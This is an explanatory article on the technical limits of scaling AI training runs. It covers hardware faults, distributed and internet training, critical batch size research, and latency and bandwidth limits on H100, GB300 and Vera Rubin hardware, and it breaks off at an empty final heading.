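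Some chips return wrong results without reporting an error, which is harder to notice than a failure that stops the job. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical errors of this kind caused 37 interruptions, all from seven servers, and some took days to trace. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

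### Several sites joined by fibre

A developer that cannot get enough electricity in one place can put copies of the model in different places. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Epoch AI worked out a much larger example, in which a 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated fibre connects 23 sites in the eastern United States. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, run about 3.7 million GPUs and do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and process 1.1 billion tokens per update. Each update would take 4.8 seconds of computing. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel the ring, and sending the gradients at 6 petabits per second would take another 190 milliseconds.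 Even if none of this communication overlapped with the computing, training would take less than 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings.

The batch size is the least certain assumption. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens, and Epoch AI gets to 1.1 billion by extrapolating from research on smaller runs. With batches a tenth as large, the sites would have to synchronize ten times as often, and the same network could add up to 45% to the training time. The example also assumes that the chips within each site can be coordinated. At the failure rates Meta reports, 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure every 30 to 80 seconds, so the run would be impossible without something like Meta's method. Distance itself seems a fairly small obstacle, but Epoch AI expects companies to fill single large campuses first because they are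 simpler to build and run.

### Training over the internet

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow to link the chips in a large training run. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days per update, and the whole run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

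DiLoCo, a method from 2023, makes exchanges between sites rare. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments. The sites then average their changes and continue from the same updated model. Later versions also shrink the messages or send them while training continues. Because the copies diverge between exchanges, the model learns less from the same amount of computation. Using eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites suggests a sixfold loss, though nobody has tried training across that many.

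*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join, the largest such run its developers knew of. A scoring system selected which contributions to use. On average, 17 participants, most with eight B200 GPUs, contributed to each exchange of updates. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

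Participants exchanged their changes to the model after every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round. An exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a model a seventh of the size.

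Each chip ran at about 530 teraFLOP/s while computing, or 24% of its 16-bit peak, based on the published batch size. Slow internet links therefore reduced this run's throughput much less than the ordinary losses inside each server did.

It is harder to tell how much the method reduced the model's quality. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and differences in training data could easily hide a loss in quality. If the DiLoCo results carry over, training across 17 sites would reduce effective compute by a factor of about 1.7.

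Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better, because they can generate rollouts with a version of the model that is a few updates old. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet will be limited more by a shortage of people willing to contribute computers than by bandwidth. The computation used in the biggest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, and estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The low end is based on Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed and with perfect utilization, it could do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP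 in 100 days. At 30% utilization, it would do 6 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The high end, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assumes AI hardware worth as much as the $30 billion of equipment used to mine Bitcoin, which earns its owners money.

Epoch AI therefore does not expect training over the internet to reach the frontier this decade. It could still complicate regulation, since a run between those two estimates might well pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without using a large data centre that a regulator could monitor.

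## Training steps that must happen one after another

Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about a million updates at 16 million tokens per update. Extra chips can shorten each update, but they cannot carry out two at once because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Within an update, the layers also have to run in order, from first to last in the forward pass and from last to first in the backward pass. Pipeline parallelism keeps more chips busy but does not change that order.

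### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the gain from adding processors to a job that is partly sequential. If n processors can share a fraction p of the work, and the rest takes the same time however many there are, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and 95 of those hours of work can be split evenly among more machines. Ten machines finish in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. A hundred machines need 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times as fast. Even a million machines need slightly more than 5 hours, so the speedup never exceeds 20.

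Each training update of Llama took about six seconds. If 0.1 seconds of that were delays that extra chips could not shorten, the run would take at least 27 hours. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the real delays are much too short to affect current runs. The delays start to matter if a larger model needs many more updates in the same few months, because each update then has to finish sooner. A developer can avoid needing so many updates by processing more tokens in each one, but only up to a point.

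### Noise in the gradient

A batch is a sample of the training text, and its gradient estimates the gradient that all the text would give. Different passages push the weights in different directions, so averaging over more of them gives a better estimate, as polling more people does. Doubling the batch makes an update almost twice as useful while the estimate is poor, but adds little once the estimate is good, because even a perfect gradient gives only the best direction for a small step.

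McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues put this into a formula in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018):

improvement per update = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size).

The noise scale is measured in tokens and is larger when the gradients of individual examples vary more compared with their average. In this theory, it equals the critical batch size. An update with a batch of that size gives half the improvement that an unlimited batch would give.

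Larger batches save updates but use more tokens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write the cost as

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size).

The table applies both formulas to a hypothetical model with a noise scale of 4 million tokens. The model needs at least 100,000 updates and at least 400 billion tokens to reach a given loss.

| Batch (tokens) | Improvement per update | Updates | Training tokens |
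|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% of maximum | 500,000 | 0.5 trillion |
| 4 million | 50% | 200,000 | 0.8 trillion |
| 16 million | 80% | 125,000 | 2 trillion |
| 64 million | 94% | 106,000 | 6.8 trillion |

Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens reduces the number of updates by 60% and takes 60% more compute. Increasing it from 16 million to 64 million reduces the number of updates by only 15% and takes 3.4 times as much compute.

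### How fast the critical batch size grows

Larger models train on more data. In every published estimate, the critical batch size grows more slowly than the amount of data, so the number of updates increases.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with compute to the power 1/6, which they present as a conjecture. Their argument starts from the reducible loss, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach. As the gap shrinks, it takes more text to tell the model's predictions from perfect ones. A gradient needs at least that much information to improve the model, so the batch should grow in inverse proportion to the gap. When model and data grow together in the best proportion, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to compute to the power 1/6, so 64 times the compute halves the gap and doubles the critical batch size.

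DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its first language models gives an exponent of 0.33, so 64 times the compute would nearly quadruple the batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that many of DeepSeek's models trained on more data than the optimum for their size. Bergsma and colleagues read DeepSeek's formula, 0.292 × C^0.3271 tokens, as a fit for the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a given model and amount of data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also distinguishes the optimal batch size from the critical one. The optimal batch is smaller because its definition doesn't count the time a larger batch saves, so DeepSeek's exponent is weak evidence about the critical batch size.

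Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text with many batch sizes, and counted the updates each needed to reach the same loss. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which training takes 20% more tokens than it does with small batches. When data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.47. When they kept the data at 3.07 billion tokens, the exponent fell to 0.087, so a model eight times as large had a critical batch size only 20% larger. When they instead trained a 302-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, the critical batch size again grew as the data increased. Most of the growth evidently came from the amount of data, and very little from the size of the model.

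Bergsma and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against training tokens and used it to find how many tokens were needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical batch size as the one that doubles the tokens needed, and found that it grew as the number of training tokens to the power 0.46. Neither compute nor loss alone explained the results. At the same loss, a small model trained on a lot of data could use larger batches than a big model trained on less data, which is evidence against the reducible-loss argument.

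The claim that the critical batch size depends on data is the best supported of the three. The two groups used different text, learning-rate schedules and definitions of critical batch size, yet found almost the same exponent. When both laws use the same definition, their predictions differ by about 45% at 100 billion tokens. The law also fits an older result for BERT, a 2018 language model trained on 85 billion tokens. It predicts a critical batch of about 12 million tokens. Reported tests of LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, showed no further speedup on BERT when the batch grew from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens.

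If model size and training data each grow tenfold, compute grows a hundredfold. The table shows what the three claims imply in this case for a developer who trains at the predicted batch size.

| Claim | Exponent of compute | Growth in batch size | Growth in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.17 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| Data to the power 0.46 | 0.23 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| DeepSeek's fit | 0.33 | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |

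Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found a less steady pattern. They took saved copies of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models from different points in training and trained each on another 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes. The critical size was the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens, with a similar curve for both models. If it stops growing, the number of updates will rise in proportion to the data. But at 17 million tokens per batch, 2 billion tokens make only about 120 updates, which may be too few for larger batches to catch up with smaller ones. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give higher values.

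They also calculated the noise scale from the gradients, as McCandlish and colleagues recommend, and got a value several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they had measured. The 2018 theory assumes the simplest form of gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions. Neither assumption holds for language models, so the formula describes the shape of the trade-off better than it predicts the critical size.

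That point also seems to depend on the training method. Bergsma and colleagues trained on 12.1 billion tokens and found that increasing the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens raised the loss by 0.029. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested another method on 10.4 billion tokens, and the final losses for batches from 0.26 million to 2 million tokens were all within 0.004 of one another.

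Applying these laws to the largest models requires a long extrapolation. Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, 28 times as many as the largest run that Bergsma and colleagues list. Their law gives a critical batch of about 120 million tokens for that much data, so Llama's batches of 16 million tokens would have needed about 13% more data than the minimum. Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked sites uses batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which is about the critical size the law gives for that run, so it would need almost twice the minimum data.

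Estimates of the optimal batch size agree much less well. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, compares laws in which it grows with data to powers between 0.38 and 0.69. His own exponent is 0.57, from a formula that gives batch size M and number of updates K separate terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ.

By this formula, even an infinite batch would leave the term C/K^γ, which is the loss from making too few updates. Schaipp warns that the fit is not fully convincing, because on one dataset it puts the lowest possible loss near zero, even though nobody can predict text perfectly.

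### Ways to need fewer updates

Since the critical batch size is small early in training, developers can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice while training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Their model reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43% fewer updates.

The best batch size schedule depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives the schedule from a simplified theory and tests it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. With a constant learning rate, the batch should start at half its average size and grow towards the end. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, a constant batch is optimal. The paper reports 6–15% better compute efficiency than with fixed batches, so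 growing batches help but don't remove the limit.

Newer optimizers seem to raise the critical batch size somewhat. Most developers have used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon, a more recent optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) compared the two on a 320-million-parameter model and found that Muon's critical batch size was as large as AdamW's or larger. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which used 1-billion-parameter models, Muon needed fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and its advantage held or grew as batches got larger. Neither result points to a gain of ten times or more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that second-order methods, which also estimate the curvature of the loss, could greatly raise the critical batch size, but doubt whether such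 methods will ever be practical for the largest models.

A developer who wants to finish training sooner can also train a smaller model on more data, which raises the critical batch size and reduces the compute needed for each update. Bergsma and colleagues found that with large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat models of 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in both compute and time. This assumes that halving the size of the model halves the time per update. If a developer has so many chips that delays determine how long an update takes, the smaller model takes longer to train, because it needs more updates and each takes about as long as an update to the larger model.

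### Depth

Larger models usually have more layers, which lengthens the sequence inside each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a formula to the models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla models:

layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27.

It gives 24 layers for a billion parameters and 120 for 405 billion, close to the 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. A model with ten times as many parameters has 1.9 times as many layers, and most of its extra parameters come from greater width. With 3.5 times as many updates as well, a run with 100 times the compute has about six times as many layer steps to do in order.

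The formula describes what designers chose, but a wider, shallower model might do nearly as well and would be easier to divide by tensor parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on the question. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, and the one with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of the one with 48. Because loss falls only with compute to the power 0.05, closing even that 3% gap takes about 80% more compute.

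Shallow models do not seem to need smaller batches than deep ones. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 to 604 million parameters, either by doubling its width or by quadrupling its number of layers, and the number of updates needed depended on batch size in the same way for both. Nobody has published a comparable test at hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Waiting for attempts in reinforcement learning

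In pre-training, the text for every update exists before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to write its attempts at the tasks, called rollouts, one token at a time. The training program can calculate the gradient only after the rollouts are finished and scored, and the next set should come from the updated model. If the tasks involve running code or searching the web, the model also has to wait for those tools, and adding AI chips does not make them faster.

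In the simplest arrangement, the update can't happen until the slowest attempt finishes. Suppose attempts take ten minutes on average but 1% of them take an hour. A batch of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one hour-long attempt, and a batch of 1,000 is almost certain to. If each attempt occupies its own share of the chips, the chips that ran a ten-minute attempt then sit idle for 50 minutes. A developer can cut off long attempts, but then the model learns less from the tasks that need the most work.

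Asynchronous methods keep chips busy by letting some write attempts while others update the model. However, the attempts then come from versions of the model that are several updates old, and what worked for an old version may not be what the new one needs to learn. The training program can correct for this by giving more weight to attempts that the new version is more likely to produce than the old one was. The correction gets noisier as the versions differ more, so developers usually limit how old an attempt may be.

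In one large run, Reflection's Beam generated more than 100 million rollouts in about 7 million chip-hours, which is roughly 41 per second, or 14 per chip-hour. If each update used 10,000 rollouts, there was an update about every four minutes. But a rollout of 50,000 tokens takes over eight minutes at 100 tokens per second, so under these assumptions the run could not have kept that pace if every update had waited for a new set of rollouts.

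Longer tasks make the limit much tighter. A three-month run lasts about 2,160 hours. If each update waits for attempts that take an hour, and scoring and updating take another six minutes, the run has time for 1,964 updates, however many chips the developer has. With more chips, the developer can generate more attempts for each update, which reduces the noise in the gradient, but with diminishing returns, as in pre-training. If the developer accepts attempts that are up to four updates old, the model can update every 15 minutes, or 8,640 times during the run.

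About 2,000 updates may be enough for reinforcement learning. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* describes experiments that ran for 150 to 450 updates. But if each task takes a full day and each update must wait for new attempts to finish, three months allow at most 90 updates. Using attempts that began up to four updates earlier raises the limit to 360.

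## The largest training run that communication delays allow

By the estimates above, a run with 100 times the compute has about six times as many layer steps to do in order. To finish in the same three months, it must do each step in a sixth of the time, and at some scale the hardware can't go that fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated two limits in 2024. Beyond the utilization limit, about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP or 40 times the compute of Grok 4, the H100s in a three-month run would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Beyond the latency limit, about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in time. Both figures are theoretical, because a direct test would take millions of GPUs.

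### The latency limit

The calculation starts from five assumptions:

- The run lasts three months, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter.
- Each batch contains 4 million tokens.
- The model has 100 layers, each consisting of two matrix multiplications.
- Every matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share it.

The 9-microsecond figure is based partly on a measurement. On an A100, Nvidia's standard software needed about 4.5 microseconds for even a very small multiplication, because starting and finishing the program on the chip takes time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubled this to include the time for messages between chips, which also take microseconds.

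An update has to go through the layers twice, forward and backward, with two multiplications per layer each way. (The backward pass also calculates gradients for the weights, but no other layer is waiting for those.) The shortest possible update therefore takes

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.

Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such updates. At 4 million tokens each, the model sees 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and at 20 tokens per parameter it can have at most 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or about 400 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training it takes

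6 × (4.3 × 10¹⁴) × (8.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Current runs are far slower than this. With 126 layers, Llama 3.1 405B could in theory have made an update every 4.5 milliseconds, but its updates took about six seconds.

Writing B for the batch size, L for the number of layers, t for the length of the run and τ for the delay per multiplication, the same steps give

latency limit = (3/160) × (B/L × t/τ)² FLOP.

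The square comes from the link between data and model size. Delays limit only the number of tokens that can pass through the model. If that number doubles, a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter can also be twice as large, so the compute quadruples. Extending a run from three months to six, or halving the number of layers, therefore quadruples the limit. An error of a factor of three in the delay would change the result by a factor of nine, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe their estimate as accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

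The limit also depends on the assumption of 20 tokens per parameter. With the number of tokens fixed at 8.7 × 10¹⁵, a developer who uses 200 tokens per parameter, roughly as Meta did for Llama 3-70B, gets a model a tenth as large, and the limit drops to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Using only 5 tokens per parameter raises the limit to 9 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article to the paper, does not consider this a plausible way to get past the limit, because a model trained on too little data gains less ability from the same compute.

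### Why utilization falls much sooner

A run near the latency limit would waste most of its hardware, because its 3.6-millisecond updates send the whole batch through the pipeline in one piece. The schedule that avoids idle time needs about two microbatches per stage. With one layer per stage, the batch splits into 200 microbatches. Each stage performs six multiplications on every microbatch, two forward and four backward, so an update takes at least

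200 × 6 × 9 microseconds = 10.8 milliseconds.

That is three times as long as before, so the run can process only a third as many tokens and train a model only a third as large. The limit therefore falls by a factor of nine, to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

On H100s, bandwidth lowers the limit much further, because multiplications below a certain size leave the chips waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out how long the smallest efficient multiplication takes on a server with eight H100s, which they treated as one large chip because the links between servers are the slowest.

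Suppose the server holds a square piece of a weight matrix with d rows and d columns and processes n tokens at a time. Its six multiplications take 6d²n multiply-adds. Tensor parallelism requires it to receive about 8dn numbers from other servers in the same time. Arithmetic grows with the square of d and traffic only with d itself, so a large enough piece keeps the network from becoming a bottleneck. If the server performs C multiply-adds per second and receives R numbers per second, the condition is

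d ≥ 4C/(3R).

The server performs 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second in 16-bit arithmetic and receives 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second, so d must be at least 26,400.

Memory sets the smallest number of tokens. For each microbatch, the server has to read and rewrite a running total of the gradient for every weight, and meanwhile it performs n multiply-adds per weight. Its memory can deliver 6.7 × 10¹² numbers per second while storing as many, so n must be at least 3.96 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹², or 591. The smallest efficient multiplication then has

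26,400 × 26,400 × 591 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds

and takes 104 microseconds. Replacing the 9-microsecond delay with 104 microseconds lowers the limit by the square of 11.6, from about 3 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy about 2.4 million H100s at their full peak rate.

A developer can go beyond this point by paying for more chips. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, using eight times as many chips halves utilization but quadruples total throughput. Once delays are the bottleneck, adding chips no longer increases total throughput.

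### What the simulations found

The formulas ignore many details, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a program that simulates training runs. It models the memory levels inside each chip, clock speeds measured under load, and the different speeds and delays of links within and between servers. For a given amount of compute, it searches the possible ways of dividing the work for the smallest cluster that finishes in three months. The program's rule increases batch size with the size of the run, to about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but the number of layers grows almost as fast, so the ratio B/L changes little.

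The utilization limit here is the training run size at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For dense models, the limit was 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on V100s (Nvidia's 2017 generation), 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network did.

The table shows the utilization limit, in FLOP, for H100s with various hypothetical improvements.

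| Hardware | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and ten times shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network speed and ten times shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Shortening the delays alone raises the limit for dense models only fivefold. An efficient multiplication takes 104 microseconds because of bandwidth, and cutting a 9-microsecond delay does little to shorten it. Faster links alone raise the limit 20-fold. They let chips work efficiently on smaller pieces, but the pieces soon become so small that the 9-microsecond delay matters. Making both improvements raises the limit 2,500-fold.

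Shorter delays are harder to get than more bandwidth, which a developer can add by buying more links. A tenfold cut would bring the delay to 0.9 microseconds, only several times as long as one access to a chip's main memory. According to Epoch AI, delays have also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

The simulation's results for mixture-of-experts models depend on the assumption that batch size can grow with the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters, which has little evidence behind it. If batch size stayed the same, adding experts would lower the limits, because the model would have more parameters and so need more tokens, while each token would use only a few of those parameters. In the formulas, the larger batch cancels this effect.

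### Faster growth in batch size

Batch size has a larger effect than any of the hardware changes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batch size grows with compute to the power 1/6. When they used DeepSeek's rule instead, in which the power is 0.33, the utilization limit for dense models on H100s rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

The effect is so large because it compounds. A larger batch allows a larger run, and a larger run allows a still larger batch. If batch size grows with compute to some power and depth grows to a lower power, with a difference of α between the two exponents, then

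limit ∝ (t/τ)^(2/(1 − 2α)).

The exponent is 2 when α is zero, as before. DeepSeek's rule makes α about 0.2, which raises the exponent to 3.3. Under that rule, even the latency limit could reach 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would need more energy than the world uses in a year.

As the previous section explained, DeepSeek's exponent is weak evidence about the critical batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called the limit they derived from it rather optimistic. Zhang and colleagues' rule has better support. It says that the critical batch size grows in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. When Epoch AI ran the same simulation with this rule, utilization started to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times the original figure.

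The 3 × 10³⁰ figure is probably a better estimate than 2 × 10²⁸, because the conjecture behind the older figure held up poorly in later tests, but it is still a very long extrapolation. A run of that size would use about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens in batches of 340 million tokens, and the largest training run that Bergsma and colleagues list used less than a five-thousandth as many tokens. The critical batch size might also stop growing. Merrill and colleagues saw it level off at about 17 million tokens, and if it stayed there while models grew deeper, the formula would put the H100 limit at about 3 × 10²⁸, close to the older estimate.

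Making models wider and shallower would help in the same way as using larger batches, because the formulas depend on batch size (B) and number of layers (L) only through the ratio B/L. Epoch AI considers this approach less likely to succeed than larger batches.

Actual training runs already use larger batches than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas assume. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and used 16 million tokens per update, or about 127,000 tokens per layer, while the formulas use 40,000. If future models keep Llama's ratio, both limits rise tenfold, to 2 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked sites relies on far larger batches than Llama's, and its total compute exceeds the original utilization limit.

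### The limit on 2026 hardware

The H100 figures are for servers with eight chips. Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks partly achieve the faster links considered in the hypothetical case. The same formulas can give a rough new estimate if the whole rack is treated as one server.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists 2,500 teraFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each GB300 chip. NVIDIA equips the rack with 72 network ports of 800 gigabits per second, one per chip. These figures imply that the smallest efficient piece of a weight matrix has 33,300 rows and columns, and the smallest efficient microbatch has 625 tokens. This multiplication is 1.7 times as large as on the H100 server, but the rack calculates 23 times as fast, so the multiplication takes 7.7 microseconds instead of 104. NVLink is just fast enough to divide that work among the 72 chips.

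Vera Rubin continues the trend. NVIDIA rates each Rubin chip at 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Each has 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, according to the IT supplier WWT, and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to the hardware site StorageReview. The smallest efficient 16-bit multiplication on a rack takes 1.8 microseconds.

The gain is much smaller for training in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Arithmetic is faster in these formats, but the partial sums that chips exchange usually need more precision. If the traffic stays in 16 bits, both d and n have to grow in proportion to the arithmetic speed, and the time for the smallest efficient multiplication grows with the square of that speed. The table applies the formulas to each case, with weights in main memory. The fixed-ratio column keeps 40,000 tokens per layer, as in the original paper. The last column uses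 Zhang and colleagues' rule for batch size and the depth rule fitted to the Chinchilla models.

| Hardware | Arithmetic | Smallest efficient multiplication (microseconds) | Limit, fixed ratio (FLOP) | Limit, growing batch (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 16-bit | 104 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 8 H100s | 8-bit | 416 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| GB300 rack | 16-bit | 7.7 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³³ |
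| GB300 rack | 8-bit | 31 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Vera Rubin rack | 16-bit | 1.8 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³³ |
| Vera Rubin rack | 8-bit | 34 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Vera Rubin rack | 4-bit | 138 | 1 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ |

For 16-bit arithmetic on the racks, the 9-microsecond delay sets the limit instead of bandwidth, so the two generations have the same values. The H100 result for a growing batch, 4 × 10³⁰, is close to the 3 × 10³⁰ from Epoch AI's full simulation, so the formula seems reasonable where bandwidth is the constraint. It is less reliable where delay is the constraint. For H100s with NVLink speed between all chips, the formula gives 3 × 10³⁰, but the simulation gives only 4 × 10²⁹.

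Short number formats speed up the arithmetic but lower the size at which a training run starts to lose efficiency. In 4 bits, a Vera Rubin rack's limit falls to about that of an H100 server in 16 bits. Each Vera Rubin chip still does far more work than an H100, so the developer loses only part of a large gain. Sending some of the traffic in 8 bits would recover part of the loss.

### Are 9 microseconds realistic?

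On racks, the delay matters more than any other number in the calculation, and 9 microseconds looks low. Epoch AI, in a wider study of what could limit training up to 2030, counted the delays separately. It used the same 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication and added 9.2 microseconds for combining results among eight chips over NVLink, for a total of 13.7. It also counted four consecutive multiplications per layer instead of two, because a real language model has attention as well as the simple layers of the 2024 model. Each layer then takes at least 110 microseconds per update, three times the 36 in the original calculation.

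Even so, the study's latency limit was higher, at 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, because it allowed nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, the size outsiders have guessed GPT-4 used. The model at the limit would have 700 trillion parameters and, by the study's figures, roughly 800 layers.

Links between servers add more latency. With ordinary InfiniBand networks, the time to combine results grows with the logarithm of the number of participating servers. Epoch AI estimated a latency of 50 microseconds per matrix multiplication for a cluster of 300 million H100s in which groups of 2,000 chips share each matrix, which lowered the latency limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty and for batches that grow with the model, Epoch AI put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

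This is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI and the study takes its multiplication delay and its rule for batch growth from the 2024 paper.

Larger racks shorten the delay only a little. With 72 chips per rack, fewer racks take part in each sum, and Epoch AI's formula gives a delay of about 42 microseconds instead of 50. If the true delay is 42 microseconds, the utilization limit for both kinds of rack in 8- or 16-bit arithmetic is about 10²⁹ FLOP with the fixed ratio and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP with growing batches. These values are more believable than the highest ones in the table. A network that connects chips more directly would avoid the logarithmic growth in delay, but would need more complicated wiring. Better software could also shorten the delay. Meta says that its own version of Nvidia's communication software saved tens of microseconds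 in Llama's training.

Distance between sites matters less than these tiny delays, because copies of a model in different places need to communicate only once per update. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop through the main American data centres. Each update needs two trips round the loop, which take 110 milliseconds, so 240 million updates fit into 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, that allows a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Bandwidth between sites sets a lower limit. With a single current switch of 51.2 terabits per second, exchanging the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model takes about 5 seconds, and the largest run would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

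### What the model leaves out

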